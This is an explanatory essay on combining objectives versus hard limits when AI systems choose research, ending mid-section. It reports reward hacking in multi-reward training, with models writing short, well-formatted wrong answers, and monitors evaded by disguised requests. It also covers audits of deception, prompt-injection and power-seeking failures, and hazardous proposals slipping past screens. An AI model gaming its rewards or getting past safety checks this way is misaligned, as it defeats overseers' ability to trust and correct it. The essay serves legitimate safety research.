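AI researchers have argued about whether a single reward is enough in principle. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton claimed in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that maximising a reward could account for all forms of intelligence, and that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They regarded methods with several separate rewards as solutions to special cases.

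Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single reward is the special case of a list of rewards with only one entry. They pointed out that weighted sums miss the options on concave parts of the Pareto front. They also noted that one number can't represent a lexicographic order, such as one where safety always comes first and capability only breaks ties.

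Their other arguments are practical. An agent trained only on a total has no basis for adapting when people's priorities change, whereas one that has learned about each score separately can adjust quickly. After something goes wrong, the developers of a single-reward system can learn only that the chosen action had the highest reward. With separate scores, they can see which trade-off the system made and what a different trade-off would have led to.

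Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied rules that rank an agent's strategies by their expected totals on several rewards. They proved that a single reward, computed from each step on its own, can give the same ranking of every strategy only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those totals. Except in trivial cases, no such reward can reproduce the ranking given by maximising the smallest total, or by a lexicographic order, which uses lower-priority rewards only to break ties.

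For example, an agent might repeatedly choose between one point of capability and one point of safety, with the aim of making the smaller of the two totals as large as possible. The right choice depends on how many points of each the agent already has, but a reward based only on the current step doesn't include that information.

The result depends on what counts as expressing an aim. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single reward can express almost any aim if the only requirement is that the intended strategy earns the most. They reject that standard because training rarely finds the best strategy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

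In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that a single reward can express people's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. One condition, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Someone who puts safety strictly first violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. They prefer a programme with capability 10 and safety 5 to one with 5 and 5, and they prefer that to one with 10 and 0. Continuity requires some gamble between the first and third programmes that they value as much as the second. But any chance of getting the third lowers expected safety below 5, so they would always refuse the gamble.

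So part of the disagreement is about values. Someone who thinks it is reasonable to accept tiny risks for large enough benefits can accept continuity, and a single reward may then be enough, but someone who thinks certain harms should never be traded has to reject both continuity and the single reward. Bowling and colleagues specify five conditions a person has to accept to rely on one reward, but they don't claim that everyone's goals must meet them.

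The theorems are less restrictive than they seem for a model that writes one proposal at a time, because a developer can reward each finished proposal with the geometric mean of its scores, which is a single number but not a weighted sum. This reward favours balance within each proposal, not across a collection of projects. Five proposals scoring (10, 0) and five scoring (0, 10) average (5, 5), which is better than ten balanced proposals scoring (4, 4), yet each specialised proposal gets a reward of zero. A laboratory that wants some projects purely on safety and others purely on capability would have to score the collection as a whole.

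### How much of a noisy safety score is real?

Even a perfect combining rule is only as good as the scores that go into it, and safety scores are likely to be much less accurate than benchmark results. Let S be the true safety value of a project, with a standard deviation of 1. The measured score is

M = S + E,

where E is an error with a standard deviation of 2 and an average of zero. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 1 for S and 4 for E. If the error is unrelated to the true value, the variances add up, so the variance of M is 5. The covariance of S and M, which measures how far they move together, is just the variance of S, because the error contributes nothing to it. The expected difference in true safety for each point of measured difference is therefore

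covariance of S and M ÷ variance of M = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 1/5.

A project that scores five points higher than another is on average only one point safer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general formula for the share of a score advantage that reflects a real difference in safety, Var(S) ÷ (Var(S) + Var(E)), where S is true safety and E is the scoring error.

This calculation assumes that true safety and the errors both follow normal distributions, that the error is independent of true safety, and that the kinds of projects don't change once people start optimising the score. Each assumption could fail. If dangerous projects tend to look safer than they are, the error is negatively correlated with true safety. When that correlation is more negative than −0.5, projects with higher scores are less safe on average.

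If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the share of the measured advantage that is real can shrink to nothing. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that under certain conditions of this kind, the average true value of the options above a cut-off falls back towards the average of all options as the cut-off rises. Under the normal assumptions, by contrast, true value always rises with the score. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true score rose at first and then fell, so regression alone cannot explain the fall.

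The one-fifth share also affects how much weight a developer should give the score. Discounting for noise can change which project ranks first in a combined reward, but not when a single score is used alone. Suppose a model picks the best of 100 proposals, and the developer cares equally about the two values, which are unrelated. Capability also has a standard deviation of 1 and is measured without error. The table gives the winner's average advantage over a typical proposal.

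| Reward | Capability | True safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Capability + safety score | 1.02 | 1.02 | 2.04 |
| Capability + one-fifth of safety score | 2.28 | 0.46 | 2.74 |

Adding the safety score at full weight gives a worse total than leaving it out, because much of the selection then favors candidates whose safety scores are high by chance. At the best weight, one-fifth, the winner gains five times as much capability as safety, although the developer values them equally. A more accurate safety score would improve the balance. If its error had a standard deviation of 1, the best weight would be a half, and the winner would gain 2.04 in capability and 1.02 in safety.

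### Effort goes where points are cheapest

Training changes what the model produces as well as selecting from it, so it also matters how much work it takes to raise each score. Suppose an hour of work can raise a capability benchmark by one point, or raise a safety benchmark by three points by making a model refuse more requests. With equal weights, all the effort should go into refusals. With weights of 0.8 on capability and 0.2 on safety, an hour on capability earns 0.8 and an hour on refusals earns 0.6, so all the effort should go into capability. No choice of weights would favour careful safety work that raises the safety score by half a point an hour, because refusals raise the same score faster.

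Experiments on language models have produced this effect with ordinary rewards. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with equal weights on a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. All three rewards measured something the developers wanted, but adding them together caused the problem, because a correct answer in the wrong format earned as many points as a wrong answer in the right format, and the format was easier to learn.

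In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for combining rewards. They rewarded Qwen models with about 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters for correct mathematical answers and added a second reward. In one set of runs, the second reward was for answers shorter than 200 tokens, which a developer might reasonably want. In the other, it was for answers that were negative numbers, which imitates a faulty grading program, since only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table gives the percentage of new problems each model solved within four attempts.

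| Reward | 1.7B, short answers | 4B, short answers | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Minimum | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
| Extra credit only if correct | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

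With equal weights and a reward for short answers, both models wrote only about nine tokens, just enough to state a guess. The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 protected the larger model from the faulty grader but not the smaller one. Li and colleagues then tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the second reward on the smaller model, but lower weights only delayed the collapse.

Part of the explanation is GRPO's adjustment, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short, the short ones get 0.1 each and the rest get nothing. After the adjustment, each short answer scores about +1.7, whether the weight on brevity is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.001. So the size of the weight has no effect on problems where every answer is wrong. But the division can't be the whole explanation, because a version of the algorithm without it also collapsed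 when the weights were equal.

Li and colleagues give a more general reason, using a simplified mathematical model. An easy behaviour always earns its point, while an attempt at the hard task succeeds, say, nine times in ten. If the points are worth the same, the easy behaviour earns more on average. They prove that GRPO then eventually trains the AI to choose the easy behaviour every time, even if the AI strongly favoured the hard task at the start.

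The geometric mean, which chose the balanced programme in the three-programme example, would have done as badly as the minimum in this experiment. Every score was either 0 or 1, and for such scores the two are equal. Under either rule, a correct but long answer earns nothing, like a wrong one, so the model gets no reward for solving the problem at length as a step towards solving it briefly. Brief guesses are sometimes right, and they earn a reward sooner.

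The last row of the table comes from a rule that gives a reward of 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct one, and 1 for a correct one that also meets the second criterion. Training with this rule preserved most of the accuracy, and the larger model's answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. The rule requires one objective to have priority. Li and colleagues choose it by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the model least, but they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that the reward matches what people want. They leave to future work the case of several equally important objectives, which choosing research involves.

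Their second rewards were artificial, and no one has run the same comparison on a model that chooses research. A model rewarded for predicted citations and for a safety rating might raise the rating the easiest way, by adding a paragraph about safeguards to every proposal without making the research safer. If the rating were hard to raise, the model might ignore it and optimize only for predicted citations.

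A similar effect can occur when some rewards vary more between answers than others. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO tends to optimise the rewards that vary a lot and ignore those that vary little. In a translation task, the model made its text easier to read but less faithful to the original. The proposed fix is to rescale each reward within the group of answers before adding them up. Rescaling doesn't make the hard objective easier, though, and this method also collapsed in Li and colleagues' comparison.

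More objectives can still help. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes image generators that dropped backgrounds or repeated the same structures when trained on a single checkable reward, and it recommends training on several rewards to reduce such shortcuts. The added rewards covered qualities that the first one had missed. However, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each extra component gives the model something new to exploit. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether a model can raise the new score without delivering what it is meant to measure.

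### Values that nobody listed

Adding terms also doesn't protect a value that is still missing. In the laboratory example, a reward that weights capability, safety and interpretability equally would lead to a score of about 5.8 on each and a total of 17.3. That is much better than the total of 10 from rewarding capability alone, but societal benefit still ends at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on how an incomplete reward can cause unlimited losses applies even when the reward omits only one value.

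Adding objectives may also make it harder to notice which values the reward still leaves out. A laboratory that rewards only benchmark gains knows that it has left out safety. If it uses a dashboard with six scores instead, the list looks complete, and the people using it have less reason to ask about a seventh.

### Revising the weights as results come in

If no fixed set of weights is reliable, a developer can change them during training. Yuan and colleagues do this automatically. For each of K scores, their method computes a priority, U, by multiplying three factors, which are larger when the score is low compared with the others, when it varies a lot, and when it has stopped improving. The new weight is

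wᵢ = K × Uᵢ ÷ (U₁ + U₂ + … + U_K).

If the priorities of accuracy, format and length are 3, 1 and 1, the weights become 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6. As the model masters the format, the format's weight falls and accuracy counts for more.

Across three sets of competition problems, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed equal weights and 60.7% after training with revised weights. But the average of its accuracy, format and length scores was higher with fixed weights (75.4) than with revised ones (66.8). Choosing a method by this combined score would have meant choosing the one that made the model worse at mathematics. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a weaker starting model, improved under both methods, from 8.5% to 15.9% with fixed weights and to 18.6% with revised ones.

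Revising the weights automatically has a serious drawback for values like safety. The method gives more weight to a score that varies a lot, on the assumption that the model hasn't yet learned it reliably. If the score varies because the measurement is poor, the developer should give it less weight, as in the one-fifth calculation. The method also doesn't account for how much people care about each objective unless they supply that information, which Yuan and colleagues let them do through an optional set of starting preferences.

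Vamplew and colleagues propose having people revise the system's priorities and objectives. The system first works out good strategies for many possible trade-offs, then follows the one that fits the current priorities. An overseer reviews the results regularly and after accidents, and can change the priorities, order more training or add an objective that everyone had overlooked, which a system that only adjusts existing weights can't do. They acknowledge that a very capable system might deceive its overseers or behave in ways too complex for them to follow.

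The reviews would also have to come at the right time. Accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' experiment collapsed within five training steps, and the lower weights that Li and colleagues tried looked safe until the collapse. A developer can save copies of the model and return to an earlier one, but only after noticing a problem. In mathematics, testing the model on new problems with known answers reveals the problem within hours. In research, a comparable check on societal benefit could take a decade, so the developer would be revising the weights using the same proxies that the model was trained to raise.

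## Do hard limits on research choices work better?

A reward that combines several scores usually lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. A hard constraint prevents this because it is a condition that a choice must meet whatever its score. The system then uses the reward only to pick among the choices that meet it.

In the earlier example, no choice of weights put the balanced programme (4 for capability and 4 for safety) ahead of both extreme ones (10 and 0, or 0 and 10). If the laboratory instead requires a safety score of at least 4 and chooses the remaining programme with the highest capability score, it will choose the balanced one.

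A limit protects only the values it covers, though. Suppose the laboratory that divides its resources among four values rewards only capability but keeps safety at 4 or more. Capability ends at about 9.2, interpretability and societal benefit still end at zero, and the total is 13.2, compared with 10 without the limit.

### Turning a limit into a penalty

Constrained optimisation means making a reward as large as possible while keeping a cost within a limit. If R is the reward for a choice, C its cost, d the limit, and E[ ] an average over all the choices a model makes, the problem is to

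maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Algorithms such as GRPO need a single number to raise. Developers can supply one with the method of Lagrange multipliers, which turns the limit into a penalty:

adjusted reward = R − λ × (C − d)

The multiplier, λ, is the penalty for each unit of cost above the limit. After each round of training, the developer updates it:

new λ = old λ + η × (average cost − d), but never below zero.

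Here η is a small step size. The penalty weight rises when the model's choices exceed the limit on average and falls when they stay under it. The developer chooses the limit, and the procedure finds the weight. A limit is easier to discuss with other people than a weight, because "no more than one in a thousand" makes sense without knowing the units of the reward.

Suppose the laboratory uses this method on its three programmes. The reward is capability, the cost is 10 minus the safety score, the limit is 6 and η is 0.1. The multiplier λ starts at zero, so the model picks the capability-only programme. Its cost of 10 is 4 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.4 per round. After three rounds λ reaches 1.2, and the adjusted rewards are 5.2 for capability only, 4 for balanced and 7.2 for safety only. The model switches to safety only, λ falls to 0.6, and the model switches back to capability only.

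In the long run, the model picks the capability-only programme about 60% of the time and the safety-only programme about 40%. Its average cost is 6, which is the limit, and its average capability is also 6. It never picks the balanced programme, because λ would have to be at least 1.5 for that programme to match capability-only and at most 0.67 for it to match safety-only. A real model would change its behaviour more gradually, but it would still be trained on a weighted sum at every step, so it would miss the balanced programme in the same way.

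### A limit on average or on every choice

The model in this example meets its limit although 60% of its choices have a safety score of zero. That would be fine if the limit were on electricity use, because high-power and low-power projects balance out. But nine harmless studies do nothing to reduce the dual-use hazard of a tenth that makes a virus more lethal.

A model can also get around a limit on average hazard by adding harmless proposals. If hazard runs from 0 to 1 and the average must not exceed 0.01, the model can write one proposal with the maximum hazard as long as it also writes 99 trivial ones with zero hazard.

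A limit that requires C ≤ d for every choice leads to the balanced programme. This stricter limit lowers average capability from 6 to 4.

The multiplier method has two other weaknesses when a single breach matters. First, it breaks the limit at the start, for three rounds in the example, because λ rises only after a breach. This does little harm if the choices are only proposals on a computer, but a lot if someone carries them out. Second, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. If a new programme scored 100 for capability and 0 for safety when λ was 1.2, the model would choose it for about 22 rounds before the penalty grew large enough to stop it.

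### Screening proposals before ranking them

The simplest way to apply a limit to every choice is to check each proposal and discard those that fail, however good their scores, before ranking the rest. This pass/fail check is called a gate, and Anthropic gave its research agents one for capability.

The weak point of a hard limit is the hazardous proposals that its check misses. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are hazardous. The check removes 45 of the 50 and no others, leaving 955 proposals, five of them hazardous. If those five were as likely to be picked as the rest, ten proposals picked from the 955 would include about 0.05 hazardous ones on average.

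Now suppose that the five score one standard deviation higher on measured gain than the others, with normally distributed scores. This could happen if the screen tends to miss unfamiliar ideas and unfamiliar ideas bring larger gains. To be in the top ten, a proposal must then score about 2.3 standard deviations above the harmless average. About 1% of the harmless proposals do so, and about 9% of the hazardous ones. The top ten contain

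5 × 0.093 ≈ 0.46 hazardous proposals on average,

some nine times what a random pick would give. There is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one of the ten is hazardous. If the gap were two standard deviations, the average would be about 1.8.

The screen is still well worth having, because with the same one-point gap and no screen, the top ten would contain about 3.5 hazardous proposals. But when a developer reports that the screen catches 90% of hazards, that figure covers all the proposals, and people act only on the top-ranked ones.

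Using the screen during training makes the problem worse. If proposals that fail the screen get no reward, the model learns to write proposals that pass, whether they are safe or are hazards the screen misses. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of a missed hazard relative to a harmless proposal. If missed hazards start as 0.5% of the model's proposals, they make up about 14% after five rounds with the same screen. A developer can avoid this pressure by keeping the screen out of the reward and applying it only to finished proposals, but some of the pressure returns if people repeatedly revise the model until more of its proposals pass.

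### Screens in AI research systems

Several AI research systems already have safety or ethics checks. Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that generates and compares hypotheses, reviews the safety of both the user's research goal and the hypotheses. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with five other systems. All six had some form of ethics review, but only three, including the co-scientist, checked the user's request. Only the paper's own system, also called SafeScientist, also monitored the agents' discussions and tool use.

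SafeScientist takes a request, has several agents discuss ideas, uses scientific tools and writes a paper. It has four safeguards:

- A prompt monitor checks the request. It combines LLaMA-Guard, a general-purpose detector of harmful text, with SafeChecker, which looks for 17 categories of risk and known tricks. If either rejects the request, the system refuses it. SafeChecker can also give a warning, for research that is risky but worth doing.
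- A monitoring agent follows the discussion and objects to dangerous suggestions.
- A tool monitor checks how agents set up simulated laboratory equipment.
- An ethics reviewer revises the paper to fit the standards of major AI conferences.

Only a refusal is a hard limit. The ethics reviewer improves a draft, so a dangerous study could come out with better wording.

To test the system, Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark of 240 risky research tasks in six fields, using language models to find the tasks and human experts to filter them. Some requests are openly malicious and some hide a harmful purpose. Others could cause harm by accident or are dangerous to carry out, such as work with infectious patients. The table shows the results for 20 biology tasks, with GPT-4o scoring safety on a scale up to 5. They gave every refused task a 5, so the last column is calculated to exclude the refusals.

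| System | Tasks refused | Safety, all tasks | Safety, answered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (Sakana AI) | 0% | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Agent Laboratory | 15% | 2.45 | 2.0 |
| SafeScientist without the prompt monitor | 0% | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| SafeScientist with SafeChecker | 90% | 4.83 | about 3.3 |

The discussion monitor and the ethics reviewer seem to have made the papers safer, since the score rose from 2.45 to 3.30 with no refusals, which is the 35% improvement that Zhu and colleagues report. The further rise to 4.83 comes entirely from refusing 18 of the 20 tasks. A program that refused everything would score a perfect 5. Zhu and colleagues say the safeguards did not reduce the quality of the papers, but with the prompt monitor on, the quality scores come from only two papers.

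The benchmark also contains no harmless tasks, so it can't measure how often the screen refuses good research. Some of its tasks might be good research with dangerous steps. A hospital studying an outbreak, for example, has to work with infectious patients and needs advice on precautions more than a refusal.

Of all 240 tasks, LLaMA-Guard alone refused 79.2%, SafeChecker alone 84.2%, and the two together 86.7%, so 32 got through. If their misses were independent, both detectors would miss only about eight tasks (3%). They missed four times as many, so they tend to miss the same requests. Adding more similar detectors would probably help less than you would expect from their separate refusal rates.

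Zhu and colleagues also disguised the tasks in seven ways. The combined monitor refused about 78% of the disguised tasks on average, and 54% under the most effective disguise. Without a monitor, GPT-4o refused 65% of the undisguised tasks and almost none under several of the disguises. The tool monitor raised the share of safe tool calls from 5.8% to 47.5% when the user was malicious, but only from 43.3% to 50.0% when the user meant well, so half of those calls still broke a safety rule. The discussion monitor's results are hard to interpret because the values in their table are labeled as placeholders.

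### The American rules on dangerous biology

Governments have much longer experience with limits on research. In May 2024 the White House announced a new policy for dual-use research on microbes and toxins. According to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024), which summarises a New York Times report, the policy replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories and extended to threats to crops and livestock. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus and was clearer than the old guidance.

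The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026 and bans federal money for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research.

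Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
3. making it resist useful drugs or escape detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a host population more susceptible to it;
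7. creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. If research could potentially produce such an outcome, a single independent review body must confirm that it doesn't meet the definition before an agency can fund it. "Potentially" means that experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, so research needs no such review if the outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely.

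The government describes the new policy as a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The broad categories of 2024 had already moved partly in that direction, so the larger change is that the government now refuses to fund the most dangerous work instead of reviewing it. The rules also now cover any biological agent. Investigators must assess their own proposals and attest to the result in writing, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared harmless each year. Researchers or institutions that violate the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

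The most important provision for a model that chooses research is the exemption for purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents on a computer. The ban covers such work only if it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. Otherwise, the rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. A model could therefore rank a thousand dangerous experiments without triggering a review, and the first check would come when a scientist applied for funding to do one of them. The White House has promised a group to monitor AI in biology.

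The new system was not yet running in November 2026. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the National Institutes of Health keeps all research it had flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until it sets its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still described that research as paused and listed no such requirements.

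### When the limit is in the wrong place

#### Choices crowd up to the limit

A hard limit on hazard doesn't reward proposals for being far below it. If more hazardous proposals tend to offer larger gains, a model that ranks the permitted proposals by gain will favour those just under the limit.

Nobody can measure hazard exactly, so a hard limit can let through proposals that exceed it. Suppose a laboratory rejects proposals with a predicted hazard above 5, and its predictions are too low as often as they are too high. About half the proposals predicted at just under 5 will really be above it. If errors are normally distributed with a typical size of 1 point, lowering the cut-off to 3 leaves a proposal that only just passes with about a 2% chance of really being above 5. But the laboratory then loses every proposal predicted between 3 and 5, including many with a true hazard below 5.

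People can work right up to a limit too. An investigator who wants a grant has a reason to describe an experiment as falling just outside the definition. Sometimes the investigator has made the experiment safer, and the American policy encourages this by requiring researchers whose work needs review to submit a plan for changing the experiment so that it can't become dangerous. The audits and penalties are for cases where only the description changes.

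#### Lists miss new hazards

A category protects people only from dangers that its writers thought of. A recent example is mirror life, microbes built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in nature, which could in theory threaten all life on Earth. The 2026 policy covers mirror organisms in a footnote to the first outcome. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that no government had yet passed a law against such research, and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature.

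Broad categories with case-by-case review can catch more than lists can. Wain-Hobson welcomes this part of the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, arguing that no number of lists could cover everything biology will produce. But someone still has to notice that a proposal belongs in review, and the policy relies first on the investigators. They may not think of misuse, just as the drug-design scientists had not.

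Case-by-case review is also slow. The American review body is supposed to finish within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in urgent cases. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of producing a hypothesis with AI to approach zero. If a model can write a thousand proposals in an afternoon and 5% need expert review, the laboratory will face 50 reviews and be tempted to leave the judgment to an automatic screen.

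#### Strict limits block useful research

Defensive research often resembles the threat it is meant to counter. To find out which mutations would defeat a drug, a scientist may have to produce a resistant microbe, and that is one of the seven outcomes. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the halted work was on antibodies with no direct link to a pathogen.

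When the president issued his order in May 2025, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported experts' concerns that its vague wording could stop studies with little risk and large potential benefits. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch, who liked the 2024 rules, says the new ones could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive".

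The government disagrees. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), says the policy does not prohibit essential medical products or countermeasures against bioterrorism. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson challenges critics to name one case where making a pathogen more dangerous, as opposed to studying its genes in other ways, helped produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. His challenge is fair for the experiments at the centre of the ban, but less relevant to the paused tuberculosis projects, where the complaint is that the limit has halted work it wasn't meant to cover.

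Even a good screen can reject more harmless proposals than dangerous ones. In the example with 1,000 proposals, if the screen also wrongly rejected 5% of the 950 harmless ones, it would discard about 48 of them along with the 45 hazardous ones. If it made these mistakes mainly on research that resembles an attack, a laboratory could lose most of its work on defence.

### What limits are good for

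The best argument for a hard limit is that no gain, however large, can justify breaking it. If a dangerous project only incurs a penalty, a high enough benchmark score or citation count can always outweigh it, and a model trained to maximise reward will search for such cases. Searching for a larger gain doesn't help when the limit applies to every choice. People outside the laboratory can also check whether a funded project breaks the limit, for example by making a virus easier to spread, without having to agree on how many citations would justify that.

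This is also why some people reject limits. Taken literally, a ban on any risk above a threshold would stop a study that could save millions of lives if its estimated risk were slightly too high, but allow a worthless study just below the threshold. People who accept small risks for large benefits would rather compare the two. The American ban isn't absolute, because a footnote to its definition tells reviewers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. This makes the rule more reasonable but brings back the trade-off that a ban is supposed to remove.

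How well a limit works depends mostly on the check that enforces it. Li and colleagues gave extra credit only for correct answers, which worked because a program could check the mathematics. No comparable check exists for dual-use hazards, and SafeScientist's monitor missed 13% of undisguised risky requests. A limit is therefore most useful when the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and when people can recognise it from a plain description of the experiment. A ban on making a dangerous virus spread more easily comes close to meeting these conditions, but a rule that research "must not make AI systems less safe" is much further from meeting them because researchers disagree about how to measure safety.

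Limits also suit some values better than others. A maximum makes sense for hazard, which people want to avoid. People want more safety value and societal benefit, but a minimum gives a model no reason to exceed it. If every proposal had to promise a measurable public benefit, the laboratory would lose much of its basic research, because nobody can yet predict its uses.

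## What happened when research agents had several objectives and a fixed limit?

Anthropic has tested a combined score together with a hard limit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the revised version of their August 2026 study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a model with a known safety flaw and asked them to train the flaw out of it. The score measured safety, and capability was protected only by the limit, which disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general tasks. This reverses the usual roles, in which capability is scored and safety is the limit.

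As in the April study of weak-to-strong supervision, the scores guided the agents' search but did not train the agents. The experiment therefore shows what happens to a value the score leaves out when agents hill-climb on that score, but not how outcome training changes a model's judgment.

### The ten failures and the score

Chen and colleagues chose ten widely studied alignment failures that a released model could plausibly show. For each, they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had a lot of room to improve. The last column of the table shows how much of that possible improvement the agents' best method achieved, using figures from the first version of the paper.

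| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
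| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
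| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

Five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, starting from four other agents' survey of published methods. In each round, an agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results and code. They could not train on benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour.

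The score for a failure combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, the evaluator calculated

gap closed = (new score − starting score) ÷ (1 − starting score),

where 1 is a perfect score. For example, the Llama model started at 0.577 on a test of whether its answers stick to a source text. Raising that to 0.789 would close half the gap.

The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%, and one that made no progress on the third would score zero. On sycophancy, the winning method closed about 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was 26%, which implies about 8% on the third.

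Chen and colleagues also enforced a kind of interpretability. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. A language model rejected the method if the paper differed materially from the code or left out a detail needed to repeat the work. This made methods easier to check but didn't keep them simple. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the methods' complexity, which rose during the search on all ten failures. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the more complex ones scored little or no better.

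### Hidden tests, larger models and audits

Each failure also had a benchmark, hidden from the agents, that tested the same weakness in a different setting. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark put the model in charge of software tools, which none of the scored benchmarks did. On all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the researchers applied a leading method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the gain persisted.

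By that stage, the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a completely independent test. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, gave a cleaner test because it had played no part in the choice. One AI invents a situation designed to provoke the bad behaviour and talks to the model for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, and the agents were also Claude models, so the auditor, judge and agents may share blind spots.

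For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking, counting only those that passed the gate and scored above zero. The table gives the audit ratings after three turns. Lower ratings are safer.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom 1% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom 10% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
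| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Above that, agents kept raising the benchmark score with little effect on the audit, and the worst deception method left the model less honest than it was with no training. There may have been nothing more to gain from the benchmarks, or such small models may have been close to their limit. Chen and colleagues also say that improvement might continue more slowly, and that four methods per failure are too few to tell.

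A side experiment on sycophancy gives a clearer example of a score improving while an audit result got worse. The experiment added a second gate, which let agents train a method only if a language model judged it sufficiently novel. The best method then closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% without the novelty requirement, but it scored as more sycophantic in the Petri audit. On power seeking, the methods found with and without the requirement had equal benchmark scores, but the novel one did much better in the audit. Each result comes from a single team, so neither is strong evidence about novelty in general.

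### Optimising a single benchmark

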